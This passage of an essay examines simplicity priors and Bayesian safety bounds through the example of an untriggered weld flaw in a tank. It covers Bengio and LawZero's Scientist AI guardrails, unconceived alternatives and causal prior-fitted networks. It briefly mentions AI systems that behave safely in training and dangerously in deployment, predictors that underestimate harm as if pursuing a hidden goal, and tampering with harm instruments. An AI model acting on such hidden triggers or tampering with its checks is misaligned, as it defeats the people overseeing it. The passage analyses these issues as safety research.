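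For most hypotheses, data make such differences harmless. Suppose each reading doubles the odds in favour of a rule about the strain in the wall. One person starts at odds of 1 to 2³⁰ and another at 1 to 2¹⁰. After 60 readings, their odds are 2³⁰ to 1 and 2⁵⁰ to 1 in favour. These still differ by a factor of about a million, but both people are now practically certain that the rule is true. But each filling at 60 bar leaves the odds on the flaw unchanged, so the difference between the languages remains in the final probabilities.

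If the tank bursts, someone who gave the flaw a probability of one in a billion loses 30 bits, while a colleague who gave it 20% loses about 2. The guarantee allows a mixture to lose 30 bits to a predictor whose description is 30 bits longer. So a prior can satisfy the guarantee and still assign a probability of one in a billion to a catastrophe that does happen.

We also could not easily check the figure of one in a billion. Even if similar flaws were a thousand times more common, we would expect to test about a million comparable tanks before finding one.

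The number of bits also depends on the question. Picking out 80 bar from 64 equally simple candidate pressures takes 6 bits. But if the engineer asks whether the tank bursts at any of the 64, she adds the equal weights of all 64 hypotheses and no longer needs those 6 bits. She still needs bits to describe the idea of a threshold, and how many depends on the language.

Ebtekar and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in AI safety. Developers may train a system to give safe responses, but the training also fits the rule "safe while E holds, dangerous otherwise", where E is a condition that holds throughout training but not in use. A simplicity prior gives the second rule less weight because of its extra clause, but how much less depends on how briefly the language can express E.

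Even when everyone agrees on q and the reference computer, they must still choose whether to treat the next filling as a continuation of the record or as the start of a new sequence. If each safe filling is written as a 0 and a burst as a 1, the safe record is a long string of zeros. Ebtekar and colleagues show that if a learner continues this string, its probability for a 1 tends to zero as the string grows. If it stores the old string in q and starts a new sequence, its probability for a 1 never falls below a certain positive value, however long the safe record. The first method minimises total loss over the whole history, while the second protects against large losses in each new episode. The engineer would have to decide which objective fits her problem before running the tank at 90 bar.

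### Criticisms and replies

Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's theory depends little on simplicity. We get the same set of priors if we replace the coin tosses with one of many other random processes, or if we start from a mixture and choose its weights by any computable rule. These priors all give a weight above zero to every hypothesis in a very large class, and the guarantee requires nothing more. Weights of 1% and one in a billion for the flaw both satisfy this condition.

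He also describes a limit on what the invariance theorem can show. If we fix two languages and let a record grow, its complexities per symbol in the two languages converge. But if we fix the record first and then choose the languages, its two complexities can differ by any amount, and two versions of the prior can give it probabilities in any ratio.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) reply in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that the choice of language matters only for short sequences, and that we can reduce the effect of that choice by placing our prior knowledge at the start of the data. This is a good answer for the strain readings, but it helps with the flaw only if the prior knowledge includes information about welds at higher pressures.

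Ebtekar and colleagues offer a stronger reply, suggesting that people agree on a reference computer with short instructions for common operations and put their other knowledge into q. If several languages are in common use, the computer can include them all, with a short pointer to select the one a program uses. This should rule out languages contrived to make one hypothesis look simple. Smaller differences remain, and each bit of difference still doubles or halves the odds on the flaw. Two engineers with different experience also have different strings q, so they can both follow the method correctly and disagree.

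Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, finds that two standard defences of the Solomonoff prior conflict. Defenders answer the objection that the prior depends on the choice of language by showing that different versions of it converge with more data, and they answer the objection that it is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. But these approximations do not always converge with one another, so defenders must either give up the convergence that was supposed to make the choice of language harmless or accept that no one can use the prior. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of reference computer, so the advice to approximate the prior hardly restricts which method we use.

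Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the prior is incomputable and use it as a standard for judging practical methods. They describe an approximation that runs all programs in parallel and halves a program's share of computing time for each extra bit of its length. It can compete with any short, fast predictor, although the extra running time grows exponentially with that predictor's length. This approach does not remove Neth's conflict.

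The philosopher Daniel Herrmann challenged a different defence of simplicity in 2020. This defence rests on bounds from learning theory that limit how far a rule's error on fresh draws can exceed its training error. The limit grows with the length of the rule's description. Herrmann denied that these bounds support a general preference for simple rules. One reason to doubt that they do is that description length enters the bounds only through the prior, and the bounds hold for any prior fixed before the data. Someone who gave the most weight to rules with long descriptions would get equally valid bounds that favoured those rules. Keinath-Esmail and Louis responded to Herrmann in 2025 with an account of the uses and limitations of algorithms that prefer short rules.

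Simon McGregor asked in 2014 whether some descriptions are more natural than others. Appealing to the vantage point answers this only relative to a particular learner. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects more broadly that "simplicity" is vague and that its relevance to decisions is obscure. Solomonoff's prior removes the vagueness once someone has chosen a language. The relevance to decisions is harder to establish, since the language alone determined the choice between $1 and $1 million.

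### Simple mechanisms that have never operated

A mechanism that has never been triggered can still be very simple to state. In fracture mechanics, a crack in steel grows suddenly when the stress multiplied by the square root of the crack's length exceeds a limit that depends on the steel and the shape of the part. An engineer who already knows this law can describe the suspected flaw in the weld by giving the length of the crack. If 8 bits specify the length closely enough, the description takes 8 bits instead of 30.

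The law that any steel wall fails under enough stress can even reverse which of the two rules is shorter. "This tank holds at every pressure" is the shorter rule for someone who knows nothing about steel, but someone who knows the law has to add an exception for this tank, which makes the rule longer. A preference for simplicity then favours the hypothesis that the tank bursts at some pressure, and the engineer has to find out whether that pressure is below 90 bar.

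Data can help with that question. She can look for cracks with ultrasound, test samples of the same steel until they break, and calculate the pressure at which the weld would fail. Her probability for a burst then depends mostly on these measurements and much less on the programming language. She still has to assume that the law applies to this weld at a pressure it has never been under. A simplicity prior supports that assumption, because a law with a special exception for this weld would take more bits to state. The prior doesn't give this support to a mechanism that follows from no law she knows, such as an undiscovered reaction between the lining and a contaminant. She would have to specify that mechanism from scratch, and its weight would again depend heavily on her choice of language.

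## Safety bounds that need the true mechanism among the hypotheses

If one engineer puts the probability of a flaw at 1% and another puts it at one in a billion, they may not have to settle their disagreement as long as they can agree on an upper limit for the risk. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators have worked out such a limit to decide whether an AI system should be allowed to take an action. They look for the most alarming theory that is still plausible. This method works only if the true mechanism was among the theories from the start.

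### A predictor without goals

Bengio helps lead LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation in Montreal. Its planned system, Scientist AI, would estimate the probability that statements about the world are true, without pursuing any goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes training that would reward the system for explaining its data and never for what happens after people use its answers. The system would also learn to distinguish "someone claimed that X is true" from "X is true", so that it explains what people write instead of imitating them. When another AI system proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a guardrail would block the action if that probability was too high.

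In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio proposed writing hypotheses as computer programs and giving shorter programs more weight, much as Solomonoff's prior does. The AI should then reject any action that a plausible hypothesis predicts will cause major harm.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain the idea with a committee whose members have different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose 99 of 100 members expect no harm from an action and one is certain of harm. The average prediction is 1%, but if the lone member is right, the true probability is 100%. To be sure it doesn't underestimate the risk, the committee has to use its highest prediction.

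A theory here is a hypothesis that assigns a probability to every possible record and to each action causing harm. In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, so the paper uses each theory's posterior to decide whether its prediction counts.

### The bound for independent observations

The simpler of the paper's two results assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the true theory has a prior probability above zero, and that no two theories predict the same distribution of observations. Under these assumptions, the posterior probability of the true theory tends to 1 as the number of observations grows.

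To get a bound, we multiply each theory's posterior, P, by the probability of harm it predicts, h. The theory with the highest product is the cautious theory. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, we have:

P(true) × h(cautious) ≥ P(cautious) × h(cautious) ≥ P(true) × h(true)

The first step holds because no theory has a higher posterior than the true theory, and the second because no theory has a higher product than the cautious theory. Dividing by P(true) shows that the cautious theory's predicted probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability.

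The result does not give the number of observations needed. On average, each observation raises the log odds of the true theory over a rival by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much their predictions differ. If the tank is sound and the pump surges past 80 bar once in 1,000 fillings, each filling adds an average of about 0.001 to the log odds against the flaw. If no filling goes above 60 bar, the fillings leave the log odds unchanged.

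An untriggered mechanism therefore violates the condition that all theories predict different observations, and the bound can be wrong. Suppose the flaw has a probability of 1% and would certainly burst the tank at 90 bar, while a sound tank has a 2% chance of bursting at that pressure from ordinary wear. Multiplying each theory's probability by its chance of a burst gives 1% for the flaw and 1.98% for the sound tank. The method chooses the sound tank as its cautious theory and reports an upper limit of 2% on the probability of a burst. If the flaw exists, the true probability is 100%, and further fillings at 60 bar will never correct the mistake.

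### How far the true theory can fall

The paper's second result allows observations to depend on one another and conditions to change over time. It also allows several theories to predict the same observations, so it can deal with the flaw. The posterior probability of the true theory need not approach 1 in this case, so the proof limits how far it can fall.

Let p be the current posterior of the true theory. Write P*(z) for the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation z, and M(z) for the average probability under all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. By Bayes' rule, the new posterior is p × P*(z)/M(z). If we define W as 1/p, its new value is W × M(z)/P*(z). Its expected value under the true theory is:

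Σ P*(z) × W × M(z)/P*(z) = W × Σ M(z) ≤ W

The sum covers every observation that is possible under the true theory, and the values of M(z) add up to at most 1. So W never increases on average, which makes it a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that a nonnegative supermartingale ever reaches a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ.

Here the starting value is 1 divided by the prior of the true theory. If we set λ to 1/(δ × prior), the inequality gives:

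P(W ever reaches λ) ≤ (1/prior) × (δ × prior) = δ

The posterior of the true theory therefore has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never falling below δ times its prior, however long the record becomes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare W to a share price. If the price had more than a 1% chance of rising to 100 times its starting value, someone could make a profit on average by buying the share and selling it if it reached that value. Such a profit is impossible if the price never increases on average.

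The bound on harm follows if we keep every theory whose posterior is at least δ times the true theory's prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always among them, so the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts is never below the true probability. The paper uses a slightly larger set, but the argument is the same.

For example, if the true theory has a prior of 1 in a million and δ is 1%, we have to keep every theory with a posterior of at least 1 in 100 million. Since posteriors add up to 1, as many as 100 million theories could qualify.

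We cannot make this threshold much higher without losing the guarantee. Suppose the prior probability that a tank is flawed is 1%, and a flawed tank has a 1% chance of passing an ultrasound test that every sound tank passes. If a flawed tank passes, the posterior for the flaw falls to about 0.01%, which is almost exactly δ times the prior when δ is 1%. Later fillings at 60 bar will not change that posterior.

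### Choosing the threshold

Nobody knows the prior of the true theory without knowing which theory is true. So when an analyst chooses a threshold, she is deciding how low a theory's prior can be for the guarantee to still cover it.

The choice of programming language therefore matters again. With a threshold of 1 in 100 million, an analyst whose language gives the flaw a prior of 1 in a billion discards it before the first filling, while an analyst whose language gives it a prior of 1 in 1,000 keeps it however many safe fillings follow. Only the second analyst will forbid a filling at 90 bar.

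Such a bound still protects against some dangers that data cannot reveal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in what counts as harm. Under the first, harm counts when it happens, and under the second, it counts when an instrument records it. As long as the instrument works, the odds between the theories stay at their prior value, so both remain in the set if the threshold is low enough. If tampering with the instrument also counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block even the first attempt.

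### When caution blocks harmless actions

The same feature can make the guardrail far too cautious. Some theories predict a catastrophe under conditions that have not yet occurred. A long safe record does not change their odds against harmless theories that fit it equally well, so it does not remove them from the set.

The theories above the threshold include some that predict harm from actions that have always been safe. One such theory says that the tank holds for 10,000 fillings at 60 bar and bursts at the next one, which fits the record perfectly. Stating the number takes about 13 bits. If the rest of the exception takes 10, the 23 extra bits give the theory a posterior of about 1 in 10 million, ten times the threshold. A guardrail that uses the highest predicted probability of harm will then forbid another ordinary filling. After 100,000 safe fillings, a similar theory about the next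 one would be close to the threshold, but theories about round numbers such as a million have shorter descriptions and would stay above it for longer.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and note that simple theories of this kind can survive any amount of data. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. That might make ordinary fillings acceptable, but to demonstrate a filling at 90 bar, the mentor would have to take the risk.

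They also tested several guardrails in a simulated game. An agent chooses up to 25 times among ten levers, each with ten known yes-or-no features. Some features each add one point to a lever's average reward, but the agent does not know which ones, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible theories. If a reward exceeds a certain limit, an explosion ends the game. Each guardrail rejects a lever whose estimated probability of causing an explosion is too high.

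Over 10,000 games, a very low threshold for keeping theories led the guardrail to reject almost every lever, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little. With a threshold close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate thresholds, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the predictions of all the theories. Since each theory has a prior of about 1 in 1,000, a guarantee with a δ of 1% needs a threshold below about 1 in 100,000, which is at the cautious end of the range.

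The game is a useful test of the trade-off between safety and reward, but it has no untriggered mechanism. The guardrail is given the cause of an explosion, whereas in the tank that cause is unknown. The guardrail's list of theories also always includes the true one, and rewards from one lever carry information about the others.

### What LawZero's safety case assumes

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present LawZero's formal case for Scientist AI in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their ideal predictor is the exact Bayesian posterior over an enormous collection of causal models, each written as a program that supplies the equation for any variable. They require every model to have a prior above zero and assume realizability, meaning that at least one model is correct. To support this assumption, they point out that programs of unlimited length can express every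 known scientific model.

They also assume that every mechanism behind a future event has operated in the past. The suspected flaw satisfies this condition, because the same equation for bursting applies at 60 bar and at 90. But past fillings show the equation's results only up to 60 bar. The assumption rules out a change in the laws of nature between today and tomorrow, but the engineer cannot learn from it what an existing law implies at a pressure she has never tried.

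LawZero's guardrail uses the average prediction under the posterior, while the earlier method uses the highest. It compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it doesn't, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large. Suppose a factory will run its tank at 90 bar if it receives a certain answer, and the chance of an accident is otherwise one in a million. If the flaw has a prior of 1%, releasing the answer multiplies the odds of an accident by about 10,000. With a prior of one in a billion, it raises them by about 0.1%. Using the average makes the guardrail less likely to block harmless actions, but whether it protects against the flaw depends directly on the prior.

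Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that the exact posterior may be wrong if there is too little data or the prior is bad. Their main theorem is about a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way, as if it had a hidden goal. They exclude errors that come merely from a lack of data. They also say that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

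A real predictor only approximates the exact posterior, which adds another source of error. The paper defines overconfidence as a gap between the predictor's probability and the exact posterior near 0 or 1. For instance, a predictor could be overconfident if it gave a harm a probability below 1% when the exact posterior was above 2%. If the predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it receives in use, the share of queries with such an error tends to zero as training continues.

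But after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues compare this to an established scientific theory that fails when an experiment first tests it under new conditions. If one query in a million concerns tanks above 80 bar, the predictor could be wrong about all of them and still have an error rate of only 1 in a million. They suggest extra caution, such as wide confidence intervals, where safety is critical.

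In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio counts it as an advantage that more computing power can bring such estimates closer to the exact posterior without new data. That would reduce the approximation error, but the exact posterior probability of the flaw after 10,000 fillings at 60 bar is still the prior.

### A list without the truth

If the true theory has a prior of zero, the guarantees no longer apply and the posterior can fail to converge. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and a learner who considers only two theories, that the coin favours heads or that it favours tails by the same amount. If the theories put the probability of heads at 60% and 40%, each head multiplies the odds on the first theory by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a difference of 100 between the numbers of heads and tails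 would be ordinary, and it would give odds of about 400 million billion to 1 in favour of a false theory. As the tosses continue, the learner will become almost certain of one theory and then the other, infinitely often.

In other cases, the posterior settles on whichever theory comes closest to the truth, as measured only by the observations. The theory that comes closest at 60 bar may be badly wrong at 90 bar.

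Scientists often accept a theory after ruling out its rivals, which is reliable only if the truth was among the theories they considered. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists should expect it to be missing. He argued from the history of science that they have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that were well supported by the evidence of the time and that later scientists accepted. He called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. We cannot solve it by examining existing theories more carefully.

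Bengio's 2024 proposal offers partial protection. An AI could read the scientific literature and include among its hypotheses every human theory that fits the data. These theories would have short descriptions, since a program could refer to a published paper instead of stating the theory in full. Bengio concluded that an AI might then miss only theories "that humans also miss". These are the theories that worried Stanford, and they include any mechanism of catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

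### Why a catch-all is not enough

The obvious remedy is to reserve some probability for the catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed this hypothesis in 1970, along with the difficulty of applying Bayes' rule to it. If C is the catch-all and H₁, H₂ and so on are the explicit hypotheses, the probability of the data is:

P(D) = P(D | H₁)P(H₁) + P(D | H₂)P(H₂) + … + P(D | C)P(C)

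We need P(D) to calculate any posterior, and P(D) depends partly on P(D | C). P(D | C) is an average over all the theories that nobody has formulated, weighted by how probable they are. No one can work out what those theories predict without first formulating them.

Suppose the engineer assigns a probability of 89% to a sound tank, 1% to the flaw and 10% to the catch-all. If 10,000 safe fillings were certain under the catch-all, its probability would still be 10% after she observed them. If they had only a 10% chance under the catch-all, its probability would fall to about 1.1%. She has no good reason to choose either likelihood.

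The catch-all also gives no definite prediction for 90 bar. If its probability stays at 10% and a sound tank is certain to hold, her overall probability of a burst could be anywhere between 1% and 11%, depending on how many of the unformulated theories imply a burst.

It is even harder to include the catch-all in a bound based on the highest prediction. Its posterior of 10% is far above any reasonable threshold, and any action, including leaving the tank empty, could be disastrous under some unformulated theory. The guardrail will therefore block everything if we keep the catch-all and assume the worst, but if we leave it out, the guarantee covers only the theories on the list.

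We don't need the catch-all to compare explicit hypotheses, because P(D) cancels out of the odds between them. The engineer can still conclude that a sound tank is 89 times as probable as the flaw. But she needs the total probability of a burst to decide whether to run the tank at 90 bar.

### Putting every program on the list

Another reply to Stanford is to choose a hypothesis space large enough to include every theory, such as the set of all programs. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues defend realizability this way, appealing to the Church–Turing thesis that a computer can carry out any procedure that can be specified step by step. The thesis alone does not show that every process in nature is computable, but it would be surprising if the flaw in a weld or a reaction in a tank's lining were an exception.

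Even a theory that the ideal prior includes can, in practice, never influence a prediction. A neural network cannot examine every program, so it has to generate the hypotheses that seem plausible. In his 2024 proposal, Bengio distinguishes three possible errors. The network may include a wrong hypothesis, give the right hypotheses slightly wrong probabilities, or miss a plausible hypothesis. He regards the last as the serious danger, because the AI could then be confidently wrong about harm. Drawing more hypotheses from the same network will rarely reveal the missing one, since the network already gives it almost no probability. Bengio suggests searching with a second, more exploratory generator.

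The size of the prior matters too. Suppose an unknown mechanism takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a harmless rule, or about 125 characters of ordinary program text. A prior over all programs includes this mechanism, but gives it a probability of roughly 1 in 10³⁰¹. Guaranteeing that it stays in the cautious set with a δ of 1% would require a threshold of about 1 in 10³⁰³. The set would then also include every other catastrophic theory that fits the record and takes up to 1,000 extra bits to describe. Someone could write such a theory about nearly any action in 125 characters, so a bound wide enough to protect against a complicated true mechanism would forbid almost every action.

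### Making room for theories as they appear

In 2016, the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed a different approach, open-minded Bayesianism, which treats the list of theories as incomplete and gives rules for extending it. In one version, the catch-all has a probability but no specified likelihood, and a new theory takes its prior from the catch-all's share. In another version, the catch-all has no numerical probability, and every probability is conditional on the truth being among the theories currently listed.

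Suppose a chemist tells the engineer that a contaminant might react with the tank's lining. The engineer moves 2 percentage points from the catch-all to this theory, leaving the catch-all with 8. She can now calculate how probable the 10,000 safe fillings would have been if the theory were true. If the probability is one half, the theory's weight drops from 2 to 1. This equals the weight of the flaw, under which the safe fillings were certain.

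This procedure lets old evidence count for or against a new theory, which an ordinary Bayesian with a fixed list cannot do. But the engineer had to decide for herself to give the reaction 2 points instead of 0.2. Until the chemist spoke, she also couldn't use the method to work out what the catch-all implied for a filling at 90 bar.

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø developed a theory of growing awareness, based on how a rational person's choices should change when she discovers new possibilities. Under their central rule, reverse Bayesianism, the relative probabilities of the possibilities she already knew about should stay the same. If an engineer gave 99% to a sound tank and 1% to the flaw, and now gives 10% to a newly discovered reaction, the first two become 89.1% and 0.9%, which keeps their ratio at 99 to 1. The rule determines how to rescale the old probabilities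 but not what probability to give the reaction. Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to people who suspect that there are possibilities they have not thought of.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that the old ratios should not always stay the same, because a new possibility can bear on the old ones. Anna Mahtani has also given counterexamples. Suppose the engineer sees an unusual strain reading and thinks brittle steel and a faulty gauge are equally probable explanations. A colleague then mentions that hydrogen can make steel brittle, which the engineer had never considered, and she realises that the tank often contains hydrogen. Brittle steel now seems more probable to her than a faulty gauge, although she has made no new measurement.

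A defender of the rule could split this change into two steps. The engineer first becomes aware of the new possibility, keeping the old ratio, and then updates on what she already knew about the tank's contents. This may save the rule, but it makes the rule less useful in practice, because her decision depends on the ratio after both steps.

Both approaches leave the initial probability of the catch-all to judgement, which past failures could inform. If investigators found that 3 of 40 earlier hazard reviews had omitted the mechanism behind a later accident, Laplace's rule would give a probability of (3 + 1)/(40 + 2), or about 10%, that the next accident will come from an omitted mechanism. That figure assumes that the next plant is exchangeable with the earlier ones. It is also conditional on an accident, so the engineer would still need the probability of an accident at 90 bar.

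## Experiments with mechanisms held out of synthetic worlds

A programmer who simulates tanks knows which ones have the flaw, so he can check a prior for it, which the engineer cannot do with her own tank. Computer scientists have trained neural networks entirely on simulated causal systems, then tested them on other kinds of systems and on real data.

### How a network learns from invented worlds

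A prior-data fitted network (PFN) is a neural network trained on many simulated datasets so that its predictions approximate Bayesian inference under the prior that generated them. Müller and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, and Stith and colleagues describe how researchers have since adapted it to causal questions. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The simulator draws an SCM at random from the prior. This fixes which variables affect which, the equation for each variable and the distribution of the noise.
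2. It runs the SCM to produce a table of observations, as if someone had watched the system without interfering.
3. It replaces the equation for one variable, the treatment, with a fixed value and runs the SCM again. This gives the true answer to a causal query, such as the average outcome if everyone received the treatment.
4. The network receives the table and the query, but not the SCM, and predicts the answer. The training program then adjusts the network's weights to make the true answer more probable.

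In a small example from Stith and colleagues, a characteristic X is pure noise, the treatment T is X² + 1 plus noise, and the outcome Y is T − X plus noise. To simulate setting T to 5, the simulator replaces the equation for T with 5. A person with X = 2 then has an average outcome of 3.

After training, the weights stay fixed. A user can give the network a real table and get an answer at once, without choosing a statistical method or fitting a model.

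Networks that only predict ordinary outcomes can also learn from real tables, because a researcher can hide a known value and check the network's guess. But a causal query may concern what would have happened to a patient under a treatment she did not receive, and no real table contains that outcome. Randomized trials give average answers for groups, but the more closely we match patients on their characteristics, the fewer comparable patients remain. Stith and colleagues conclude that real data cannot provide enough reliable answers, of enough different kinds, to train a causal network.

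### What such a network would answer about the flaw

Suppose a programmer trains a PFN to give the probability q that a tank will burst at 90 bar. Training penalizes the network by −log q if the simulated tank bursts and by −log(1 − q) if it holds. Many simulated tanks could have produced the same table of fillings. If a share s of them burst at 90 bar, the average penalty for that table is:

−s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q)

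This is lowest when q equals s. A perfectly trained network therefore outputs s, the posterior probability of a burst under the simulator's prior.

If the tables contain only fillings below 60 bar, the network will repeat the share of flawed tanks that the programmer chose, whether 1% or 20%.

If the training data includes no simulated tanks with the flaw, the network can only apply the burst rate it learned from other mechanisms. For example, if 5% of the simulated tanks burst at 90 bar because of hidden corrosion, it will also predict a 5% chance for a tank with the flaw.

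The theory behind existing causal PFNs reflects this limit. Balazadeh and colleagues released CausalPFN in 2025 to estimate the average outcome of a treatment. They proved that its ideal estimate converges to the truth as the table grows if and only if the data would determine the answer in every world the prior allows. Their proof that training leads to the correct posterior also assumes positivity, meaning that every treatment has some chance of occurring, in almost all simulated worlds. Robertson and colleagues released Do-PFN in the same year and deliberately trained it on some worlds where the data do not determine the answer, so that the network can learn to report more uncertainty there.

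### Changing one part of the world at a time

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning*, tested networks on simulated worlds that differed from the training worlds in one respect. The networks receive 200 observations of ten variables and predict which variables directly affect which others.

The simulator had three types of mechanism: straight lines, polynomials and smooth random curves. It arranged the causal links either evenly at random or around a few hubs, and it could vary the noise distribution. For each test, Deng and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 worlds. The network's score is the chance that it ranks a true link above a pair of variables with no link, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

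They report detailed figures for a network called SiCL, which finds links but not their direction. The averages in this table cover six kinds of test world.

| What was new in the test worlds | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Only the particular graphs and equations | 93% | 81% and 100% |
| The arrangement of links | 80% | 66% and 94% |
| The distribution of noise | 80% | 60% and 92% |
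| The type of mechanism | 68% | 58% and 84% |
| Only the combination of familiar parts | 78% | 64% and 91% |

A new type of mechanism reduced the network's performance the most on average, leaving it with about 40% of its original advantage over guessing. In two of the six kinds of test world, however, a change in the links or the noise reduced performance more. Deng and colleagues found the same general pattern with a second network, AVICI, which also infers the direction of each link.

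Each of these networks had trained on a single type of mechanism. If the number of types limits what a learner can infer about a new one, each network had a sample of one, so the test is weak evidence about a network that has learned from 50 types.

The last row of the table shows a test that held out only combinations. The network had trained on all three types of mechanism, both arrangements of links and the relevant kinds of noise, but never in the combination that appeared in the test. The surge on a frosty night is a similar case. The drop from 93% to 78% suggests that the network had not learned to combine familiar parts. Deng and colleagues conclude that such networks memorize particular configurations, but their mixed training set contained only about 330 worlds of each kind, and a larger set might have reduced the drop.

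Even the test with a new type of mechanism is easier than the engineer's problem, because the new mechanism affects the data that the network receives. A network trained on straight lines could, in principle, detect that the points now follow a curve. But a flaw that opens at 80 bar does not affect the data from fillings at 60 bar.

### Training on one family and testing on another

A second set of experiments showed a milder loss. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the effect of every variable in a table on an outcome. They define the effect as the average change in the outcome, in standard deviations of the outcome, when someone raises the variable from one standard deviation below its mean to one above.

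The main network trained on about 1.2 million simulated worlds from 11 families, including linear equations, polynomials, small random neural networks and systems with hidden common causes. The test worlds had new graphs and equations but all came from the same 11 families. The correlation between the network's estimates and the true effects ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 and was lowest for linear systems with a hidden common cause.

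To see how well training on one family carries over to others, Flaxman and colleagues also trained seven smaller networks, one on each of the seven families. They tested these and the main network on 200 new worlds from each family. The small networks did well on their own families, and their performance on the others "does not drop too drastically".

The loss may be milder partly because the families resemble one another. Five of the seven include linear terms, some with hidden causes, squared terms or columns rounded to two values. Training on one of them covers much of what a network must learn for the other four. The tasks and scores also differ from those of Deng and colleagues, so we cannot compare the sizes of the two losses directly.

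The main network did better than the small ones, but it was larger, had trained for longer, and had already been trained on the types of mechanism in the test. Training it on ten families and testing it on the eleventh would show more fairly whether variety helps with a type absent from its training data.

Linear worlds with Gaussian noise were the hardest, and for these the paper proves a limit that no amount of training can remove. Suppose X and Y have a correlation of 0.6. If X causes Y, the effect of X is 1.2, and if Y causes X, it is zero. Gaussian data fit both directions equally well. A network trained on equal numbers of both kinds of world should output the average of the two effects, 0.6, and its squared error will be 0.36 whichever direction is true. No method that uses only the observations can guarantee a smaller error.

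The results depend heavily on the balance of the training worlds. If X is the cause in 90% of them, the best answer is 1.08, and the average squared error on new worlds with the same balance falls to 0.13. If Y is the cause in 90% of the test worlds instead, the same network has an average squared error of 1.05, and its user could not detect the problem from the tables.

### Proteins, genes and a tunnel of light

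When researchers move from simulated worlds to real ones, they no longer control which parts are new. A real system may differ from the training worlds in its mechanisms, noise and causal links all at once.

Deng and colleagues tested a public version of AVICI that had been trained on a wide range of graphs, mechanisms and noise. It scored 97.8% on random curves with Gaussian noise, which its training had covered, and 62.3% on real measurements of 11 proteins. PC, an older method that searches for causal links by testing which variables are statistically independent, scored 61.1% on the first test and 67.1% on the second.

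Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that such networks overfit their simulated training worlds. But other methods that had never trained on simulated worlds also did much worse on the proteins, and one fell from 87.6% to 64.9%. So part of the drop must come from the difficulty of the protein data or from errors in biologists' agreed graph. AVICI's five-point deficit against PC is also weak evidence of overfitting, because it comes from a single graph of 11 proteins.

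Sypniewski, Olko and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks*, found a similar contrast with a different design. They used TabPFN, a PFN for ordinary prediction, to score how well each candidate graph explains the data, and a separate program to search for the best graph. TabPFN scored graphs very well on small simulated systems. With five variables and 125 observations, an average of 3,137 wrong graphs scored better than the true one when the researchers used ordinary neural networks, compared with 0.07 when they used TabPFN.

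The next table gives the number of errors in the final graph, counting missing, extra and wrongly directed links. Causal Chambers are small laboratory devices whose causal structure is known. SERGIO simulates gene activity using equations designed by experts. DCDI is a method that trains neural networks from scratch on each dataset.

| Test system | TabPFN with graph search | DCDI | PC |
|---|---|---|---|
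| Random graphs, 10 variables | 1.4 | 17.3 | 18.4 |
| Random graphs, 30 variables | 17.5 | 38.9 | 59.8 |
| Causal Chambers, 20 variables | 44 | 49 | 38 |
| SERGIO | 31.6 | 29.1 | 30.9 |

The large advantage on random graphs disappears on the other two systems. On SERGIO, the differences are within the margin of error, and the result for Causal Chambers comes from a single graph. Sypniewski and colleagues suspect that TabPFN's training worlds resemble the random graphs much more than they resemble genes or laboratory devices. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training worlds.

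Flaxman and colleagues also used one of the Causal Chambers, a tunnel with coloured lights, polarizers and sensors. An experimenter can measure each light's true effect on a sensor by setting the lights independently. The blue light had an effect of 1.70, but the network estimated 0.66. It estimated a larger effect, 0.92, for an infrared sensor than for any of the lights, although the infrared sensor records light and changes nothing.

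The infrared readings follow the lights so closely that the network could not separate them. An ordinary regression that used the known causal graph estimated an effect of only 0.03 for the same sensor. The network's estimate did change a lot when Flaxman and colleagues resampled the data, which would have given a careful user some warning.

### Trials with people

The evidence from studies of people looks better, but the tests are often easier than they seem. Stith and colleagues compared Do-PFN, CausalPFN and a third network, CausalFM, on data from a well-known study of job training. The benchmark keeps the participants' real characteristics and the record of who actually received training, but a model simulates everyone's earnings so that the true effects are known. Stith and colleagues report that causal PFNs match or outperform leading methods that must be fitted to each dataset. Cresswell,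 one of the three people who wrote the review, also worked on CausalPFN.

In this benchmark, earnings depend only on job training and on characteristics that the network can see, so no hidden cause can affect both who gets training and how much they earn. This suits CausalPFN, which was trained only on worlds without such causes. In a real study, however, we could not tell from the data whether one existed.

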